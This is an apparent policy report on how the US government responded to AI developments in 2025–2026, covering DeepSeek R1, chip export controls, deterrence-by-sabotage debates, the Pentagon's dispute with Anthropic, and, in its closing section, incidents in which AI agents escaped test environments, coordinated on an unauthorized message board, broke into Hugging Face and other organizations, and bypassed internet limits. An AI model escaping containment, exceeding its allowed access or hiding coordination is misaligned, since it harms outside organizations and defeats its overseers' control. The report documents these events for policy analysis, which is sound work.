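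The figure for the final training run has held up fairly well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3 and gets about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's number. This check relies on DeepSeek's own account of the model's size and training data, and it doesn't cover what the company spent beforehand. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's lifetime spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek later gave the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 as $294,000. The final runs were therefore cheap compared with the cost of building a company that could carry them out. Comparisons with GPT-4, which cost perhaps $50 million to $100 million, also overstated DeepSeek's advantage, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling quickly since then.

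Investors took a week to react. On January 27, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's US download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history, and the Nasdaq index fell about 3 percent. Investors feared that good models would need far fewer chips. But cheaper models can also attract more users and so increase total demand for chips, and by late June Nvidia's share price had passed its old record.

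### What Washington did

The same day, Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also called cheaper methods good news because American companies could use them too. In the table, "restriction on the rival" means a measure that constrains Chinese developers but not American ones.

| Date in 2025 | Measure | Type | Under way before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
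| January 21 | Companies announce Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan, at the White House | Acceleration | Yes |
| January 23 | Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days | Acceleration | Yes |
| From January 24 | The Navy, NASA, Texas and others bar DeepSeek from official use | Restriction on the rival | No |
| January 29 | Senator Josh Hawley introduces a bill to cut AI ties with China | Restriction on the rival | Unclear |
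| February | House members introduce a ban on DeepSeek on federal devices | Restriction on the rival | No |
| April 9 | Commerce tells Nvidia it needs a license to sell H20 chips to China | Restriction on the rival | Officials had discussed it under Biden |
| April 16 | House Select Committee on China publishes its DeepSeek report | Calls for restriction on the rival | No |
| May 13 | Commerce drops Biden's limits on chip sales to most other countries | Acceleration | Industry had fought them since January |
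| July 14 | Nvidia says officials have promised H20 licenses | Eases restriction on the rival | No |
| July 23 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Mostly acceleration | Ordered January 23 |

The acceleration measures mostly came from plans that predated R1. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, and the $500 billion investment plan, announced a day after R1's release, must already have been in preparation. R1 strengthened the case for these plans. Technology companies did not cut their spending in response to R1 either. In early February, Alphabet announced about $75 billion of capital spending for the year, and Amazon about $100 billion.

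The device bans are the clearest case of a trigger, though they were small and officials already had the 2022 TikTok ban as a model. Hawley's bill would have gone much further by prohibiting trade and joint research in AI with China. The measure that became law was narrower. A section of the annual defense act, signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems.

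The House Select Committee on China, in its bipartisan report *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". It accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, copying American models and using Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. It quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead at about three months, while some in the industry claimed 18. The committee recommended tighter export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise" in advanced AI, but did not ask the government to build AI systems itself.

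The House Select Committee on China made some claims that went beyond its evidence. Its executive summary stated that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that are "currently" restricted. Nvidia had legally sold some of those types to China before the rules changed. It designed the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, to comply with the 2022 controls, and Washington did not restrict that chip until October 2023. Nine days after publishing the summary, the committee stated as fact in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that chips had been "illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies.

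The dispute over the H20 shows how unstable the policy was. Nvidia had made this weaker chip for China after the 2023 rules, and it was well suited to running models like R1. Chinese orders rose after R1's release. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock because of the April license requirement. By July, during trade talks in which Washington wanted Chinese rare earths, officials had changed their minds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China an inferior chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent share.

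DeepSeek's performance supported both sides of this argument. Opponents could say the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to the frontier anyway. Supporters could quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes a middle position, arguing that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building near-frontier models. Controls could still slow that country down a great deal without contradicting this conclusion.

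The Action Plan called for faster permits for data centers, more electricity and lighter regulation. It also encouraged American open-weight models, probably in part because of R1. The recommendation closest to state control was that the Pentagon arrange priority access to private computing power for national emergencies, through agreements that companies could decline. Licensing let officials decide which foreign customers Nvidia served, but none of the measures in the table gave them control over what American AI developers built.

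### The accusation of copying

Distillation is a routine technique in which one model is trained on another's answers. DeepSeek used it to make smaller versions of R1. Chinese companies are accused of doing it with American models, without permission and on a large scale. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, claimed on January 28, 2025, that there was "substantial evidence" of this, and OpenAI said the next day that it had seen signs of it. The House committee rated it "highly likely" in April.

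The accusations grew more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. In April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

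Outsiders can't check most of this because the companies hold the account records, and the companies also gain from stricter rules on their competitors. DeepSeek has conceded that V3's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but said this was not deliberate. R1-Zero's improvement at math is evidence that DeepSeek could produce reasoning ability itself, though it doesn't show how much the underlying V3 model depended on American ones. The committee called distillation "unlawful," but although it breaks the companies' terms of service, courts have not settled whether it breaks the law.

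Officials who think R1 was mostly a copy will want to protect American models, which leads to identity checks on customers and closer work between the labs and the intelligence agencies. Officials who think DeepSeek developed it independently have more reason to worry about the pace of American research. The accusation of copying therefore moved attention away from a crash program and toward security requirements, a mild form of state control.

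### How much the episode proves

In one respect, R1 was a fair test of whether a rival's breakthrough could trigger a state AGI program, because it frightened people. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI two months earlier. Officials who wanted such a project had both a plan and an occasion. The closest they came was the Genesis Mission of November 2025, whose urgency Trump compared to the Manhattan Project's in his order. It gives scientists AI tools and access to the national laboratories' data and computers, but leaves frontier development to companies.

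In other respects, R1 was an easy test for Washington. Because the model was open, American engineers could take it apart within days and use anything helpful they found. It was also a civilian product. And it did not put China ahead, so Washington did not have to decide how to respond to an American lag. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 came out, and released a smaller version of it on January 31.

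*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that helps explain why closeness still matters. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and the first to reach AGI receives A while the other receives B. Accelerating is worthwhile when the extra chance of being first, multiplied by (A − B), exceeds the extra risk. News that a rival is close can increase that extra chance, since speed matters most in a tight race. But the government needs to run its own AGI program only if it thinks the companies aren't fast enough, and in 2025 they were fast enough.

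### If the breakthrough were military

Analysts could download R1 and measure its abilities. If China secretly built a system that could, for example, disable air defenses, American officials might have only an intercepted message, a defector's account or satellite pictures of a data center. Each agency would interpret this evidence in light of its own worries. The people with the best information couldn't publish it, while those arguing for a bigger budget could leak the parts that helped their case. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress toward superintelligence is harder to observe reliably than some advocates of deterrence acknowledge.

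The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is the classic case of overestimating a rival after its breakthrough. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans took it as evidence of how many long-range missiles the Soviets had, which they could not see. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that Moscow could have 100 of these missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he would not reveal them. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961 satellite pictures helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had, but Kennedy still went ahead with a large missile buildup.

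Sputnik also led the government to create NASA in 1958, which is a better precedent for a state program than anything that followed R1. But the government was already paying for almost all American rocket work, while it pays for very little of the work on frontier models.

There is plenty of public evidence of Chinese military activity in AI, but no known breakthrough. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior US official had accused DeepSeek of aiding China's military and intelligence services. In October it described tenders and patents that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco said could use them to drive itself on support missions. The House Select Committee on China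 claims that military research institutes have used DeepSeek's tools to write code and to develop models with possible uses in cyberwarfare. In 2026 the Georgetown group published a study of thousands of the military's purchase requests, covering areas such as drones and decision support.

These documents record what the Chinese military wants and what its suppliers advertise. They don't show what works in combat, and they probably wouldn't include a real breakthrough. A US official could read the same tenders as proof of a dangerous program or of an army still trying to buy basic tools.

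### Sabotage instead of racing

A government that believed its rival was about to pull ahead could try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will do this by default. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

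*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Rivals could not trust a promise not to use those weapons, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. They would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it finished, and they could do so because frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centers and on companies with weak security. Their options would range from spying and covertly tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and wider war. The paper concludes that no state aware of this threat would dare to try for a monopoly.

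*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake because China would notice it and respond. The paper favors keeping projects open enough to inspect and agreeing on what would provoke an attack.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the problem as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then gets more from sabotage whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both sabotage and each gets 1 instead of 3.

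Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes to the model, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible once he includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control. These results depend on the payoffs he assumes, and the model can't show that leaders in Washington and Beijing have them.

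Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that MAIM's threat of sabotage is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. He also thinks the analogy with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear deterrence relied on each side's ability to retaliate after being hit, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object partly because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well risk continuing.

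The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions how much sabotage can achieve, since developers save copies of a model as they train it and can return to the last good one. It estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, hit only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises its author had seen, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. The paper also finds the plan circular, because a state would use the threat of attack to win inspections but would need inspections to tell when the threat should apply.

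Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They name a large fleet of AIs designing its successors without people as one fairly clear trigger for sabotage, and they expect superintelligence to follow months or years later. They add that vague threats can work, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

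The trigger is weaker than its proponents suggest. AI's share of research work can grow gradually, as it was already doing when Amodei described it in September 2026, so a state watching for full automation has no obvious day on which to act. The proponents' best point is that an attack can be useful without stopping a project. If it delays a rival by six months and shows how seriously the attacker takes the matter, it may lead to negotiations.

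Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, tries to quantify the theory. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack effectively enough to delay the United States by six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Their product is about 25 percent. By his definitions, though, the chance of a six-month delay is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), because the last step concerns only the American response. The inputs are one person's judgment, but they make war or sabotage likely enough that a planner should consider them.

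Others at RAND favor preparation over threats. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects while they disperse data centers and strengthen ordinary infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

Delaney suggests that people who favor mutual sabotage should oppose the highest level of security at the labs, so that rivals can see in, while people who favor racing should harden the data centers in advance. No company can defend a data center against missiles or a determined foreign intelligence service without the government's help. If Washington came to expect sabotage, it would probably impose guards, clearances and military sites on the labs, and could gain much of the control it would have under a state AGI program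 before anyone had decided to start one.

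## Claude Mythos Preview and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's clash with Anthropic in 2026 began over two clauses in a contract, not after an attack, an accident or a foreign breakthrough. By the end of February the president had told every federal agency to stop using the company's models, and by May officials were reportedly deciding which outsiders could use its newest one.

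### Two clauses

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. That fall, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its remaining limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all of them except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

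Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. He also argued that a promise to follow existing surveillance law would not protect people, because Congress wrote that law before AI made it possible to do so much with their data. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any conditions at all. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

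Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the government would have little reason to force a company it considered a security risk to supply it.

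Amodei refused, and Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic. On February 27 President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic and sell cloud services to the military. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

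### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures challenged in her court, and on August 27 she ruled against the government. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would. She was struck by how the government's reasons changed. In mid-March Michael warned that the company might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had given evidence that it can't reach its models once they are running on military systems, he dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might supply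 a harmful update.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's argument from the 1952 steel seizure case, because the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies what to stop using. The steel ruling protects companies from presidential seizure far better than from the loss of government business.

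The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever the motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. He also thought that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

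The judges seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from some of the same incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had noted that when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked quickly to fix the problem. On the complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, she found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. The appeals court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it cited the "active military conflict", according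 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war therefore helped the government win part of the dispute, though no attack had started it.

The appeals court's reading of the law could apply well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review suggests that the government could now exclude a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that officials could use the law against any contractor whose lawful restrictions they disliked. Nearly every AI developer has a usage policy, so the court's reading gives the Pentagon a strong argument in its next negotiation with any of them.

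On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

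Meanwhile, in September, the Pentagon was about to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth's broader ban on doing any business with the company did not survive Lin's ruling.

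Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change vendors, but it does not justify making a contractor's accountants stop using Claude.

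It is also unclear whether the Pentagon held other companies to the same standard. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it said that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits closely resemble the two that Anthropic would not give up, though the wording may matter. In a staff memo that leaked in March, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

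### The model that officials wanted anyway

On April 7, 2026, with both lawsuits under way, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would give selected companies and organizations, but not the public, access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand. Ten days later, Amodei and the White House discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

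The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured Mythos's hacking ability on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In May, the blogger thezvi quoted the institute's results in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. Those results were for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one the institute had tested first.

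| Cyber range | Mythos Preview (newer version) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |

No model had solved Cooling Tower before. The gap on The Last Ones is weak evidence that Mythos is better, because with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would produce a lead that large for Mythos about one time in eight. The security company XBOW also tested Mythos and found it extremely powerful at auditing source code, weaker at confirming that a flaw could be exploited, and prone to overstating the importance of its findings. More worrying for a regulator, the institute found that the newer version did much better than the earlier one, although Anthropic had not announced a new model. A government that tests a model only once, before release, could miss improvements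 like this.

The commentator thezvi writes that by May, Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access to Mythos and the White House had refused. He describes the Commerce Department as deciding who could have the model while the intelligence agencies fought it for control of the process. He dismisses a shortage of computing power as an excuse for the refusal, and quotes Logan Graham, who runs Glasswing at Anthropic, saying that computing power had never limited the rollout. Germany had also asked for access, and thezvi believed that Washington was blocking it, though he was not confident. These details remain uncertain because he relies partly on what others told the press.

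Commerce runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already had voluntary testing agreements with developers, but thezvi puts its budget at only $15 million. The NSA has many more experts and can test models against classified information. It also uses such models itself, reportedly to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Because the NSA breaks into foreign computers, it has reasons both to want a powerful hacking model and to keep others from having it. It was in a similar position with the Windows flaw behind WannaCry.

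### How approval works now

In late May the White House withdrew a planned executive order on the release of frontier models, then issued a slightly modified version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Participating companies let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release, under confidentiality protections and using classified benchmarks. According to Broadband Breakfast, the NSA runs these tests, so the intelligence agencies appear to have won at least the argument over who does the testing. OpenAI has continued to suggest that CAISI could run federal testing.

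The executive order is the only legal basis for this process. It directs federal agencies and rejects licensing, so a lab can legally skip the tests or release a model that did badly on them. Any pressure to cooperate comes from the government's power to buy models and decide on export licenses, and from its dispute with Anthropic, which showed how it may treat a supplier that refuses it. This may be why several executives reportedly think they are now expected to give the government early access.

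The voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September adds auditors but gives no official the power to approve releases. At a White House meeting on December 3, which Anthropic attended, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

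The June order probably did not cause the suspension of Claude Fable 5 that month. Anthropic had already judged the model ready for the public. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak the model, or get around its safeguards, but had given no specifics. Press reports said Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted officials. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Nothing public suggests that a 30-day test found the jailbreak, and even if one had, the order would not have let officials halt a release.

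The Cairo Review could not identify a settled legal authority for the government's decision, and describes it as improvised by cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House. The government may have used export controls, since complying with them could mean withdrawing a model from everyone. Amazon's role was unusual because it invests in Anthropic, runs the computers that Claude depends on, and was apparently in a position to tell the government that a model was unsafe.

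### The NSA's warning about encryption

On December 2 the NSA urged operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption in use today, which it could not easily have found by testing their products. An official would not say which companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a joint statement supporting the upgrade, WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports, but so did Apple, Oracle and others, so the list of signatories does not identify who made the discoveries.

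Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its own finding that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography. The official said that the NSA was responding to a different finding. Two widely adopted post-quantum standards, including the one for exchanging keys, depend on that mathematics. The method is far from a practical attack, and Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Still, Anthropic was now somewhat less confident in the long-term security of lattice-based cryptography, which the government wanted everyone to adopt faster.

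The NSA and two other agencies also said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The warning mostly sped up existing plans. New purchases for national security systems already had to resist quantum attacks from January 1, 2027, and an earlier executive order had moved the deadline for the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The NSA asked agencies to list the encryption they use and to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix right away, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

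As far as is publicly known, no law required the companies to disclose anything. They told the government first and gave the public very little detail. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not share all the details yet. Secrecy is sensible if the details would help attackers, but it means that officials and a few companies know about a serious weakness that most of the encryption's users can't assess.

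### Executives talk about nationalization

In March, soon after the Pentagon's ultimatum, several industry figures publicly discussed the state taking over AI. According to Futurism, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely "on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a data company with large military contracts, warned that Silicon Valley would bring about nationalization if it both took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Elon Musk called this a "good point".

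These remarks are weak evidence about the government's plans. OpenAI had just made a deal with the Pentagon, and Karp's warning was also an argument for companies to behave more like his own. The technology journalist Kevin Roose worried that the Anthropic dispute might be an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. Later, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

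Inside Telecom's *State, Pentagon Want to Seize Control of Frontier AI Labs* reported in April that legal scholars thought full nationalization unlikely because of constitutional and economic barriers. Part of the constitutional problem is the one Truman faced when he seized the steel mills. The government would also owe compensation, which could be enormous for Anthropic, since investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion after the Pentagon excluded it. A takeover would also raise questions about intellectual property and liability that would take a long time to resolve. Inside Telecom adds that the government already has a lot of influence through its contracts, and that it has usually taken over industries only during world wars or financial collapses.

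### Soft nationalization, or a quarrel over a contract

Of the three predictions, soft nationalization fits these events best. The government used its buying power to punish one lab for the conditions it set, delayed wider access to a model, and temporarily restricted another that its developer wanted to sell, without taking ownership of anything. If the accounts of Mythos are right, officials also used their power of approval to steer one company's customers, which goes beyond regulation.

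The dispute gives almost no support to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project, because a government gathering the best researchers for one project would be unlikely to begin by driving away the lab that had built the most capable hacking model. His forecast runs to 2028, however, and the NSA's use of Mythos fits his claim that the national security agencies would want the best models for themselves. The Three Mile Island prediction has slightly more support, since Fable 5 led to calls for formal review, but there had been no serious accident, and the resulting process was voluntary.

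Most of the dispute can be explained as an ordinary contract disagreement. The Pentagon wanted different terms, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon went elsewhere, though with far more anger and legal threats than usual. The appeals court came close to this view when it traced the designation to the contract and not to Anthropic's politics. Labs that slow themselves down also give officials less reason to restrict them, and Anthropic restricted Mythos before anyone in government told it to. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that in November the company said it would give each new model six extra weeks of safety work before large-scale training, at least until January, and that it had moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. Amodei said that no incident at the company had prompted this.

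The more ordinary explanation accounts for the lost contract and the limited release of Mythos. It doesn't explain Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, which went well beyond changing suppliers, or the refusal to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos, if the reports are accurate. Fable 5 is the hardest case to explain this way, because the government overrode a company's judgment about a finished product. Officials have not published their evidence of the jailbreak. If it was strong, the suspension looks like an ordinary safety measure that lacked a clear legal process. If it was weak, soft nationalization had gone further by June than the voluntary wording of the executive order suggests.

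## The rogue AI agent incidents of 2026 and the government response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The government's dispute with Anthropic had begun earlier, without any such accident. After the break-in, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had done something similar. Nobody reported any deaths, and the known damage was small. Over the next five months, members of Congress wrote bills that would let officials block a model or shut it down, while the White House asked the companies for promises.

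### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents running on two of them escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

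Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the agents took tens of thousands of actions during the attack. The agents were loose on the internet for four days, got into at least four other online services and targeted a customer of another AI company, according to an opinion piece on the website of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026).

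METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published its own findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The first news reports described an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR thought the agents were mostly trying to understand how the test was scored. Either way, the attack resulted from how OpenAI had trained and contained the agents, and no enemy had sent them.

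On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organizations during hacking tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The opinion piece on Lieu's site attributes these breaches to an outside vendor that mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. A more careful setup would probably have prevented them. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents got out through a previously unknown weakness. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

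On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training and tool-using work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

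### Two days after the talks

According to Kahn and Forlini, officials used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, and the controls also covered Mythos. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic improved Fable's protections and promised to help design a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

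OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said was at the government's request. The company discussed the model's safeguards with officials and released it widely on July 9. Two days later, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model began attacking Hugging Face.

The talks concerned what customers could do with the model, but the attack came from inside OpenAI. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover models that companies use internally. Even strict approval of releases gives a government little influence over a company's own tests.

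### From July to December

House members introduced two bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have the Commerce Department oversee the largest developers.

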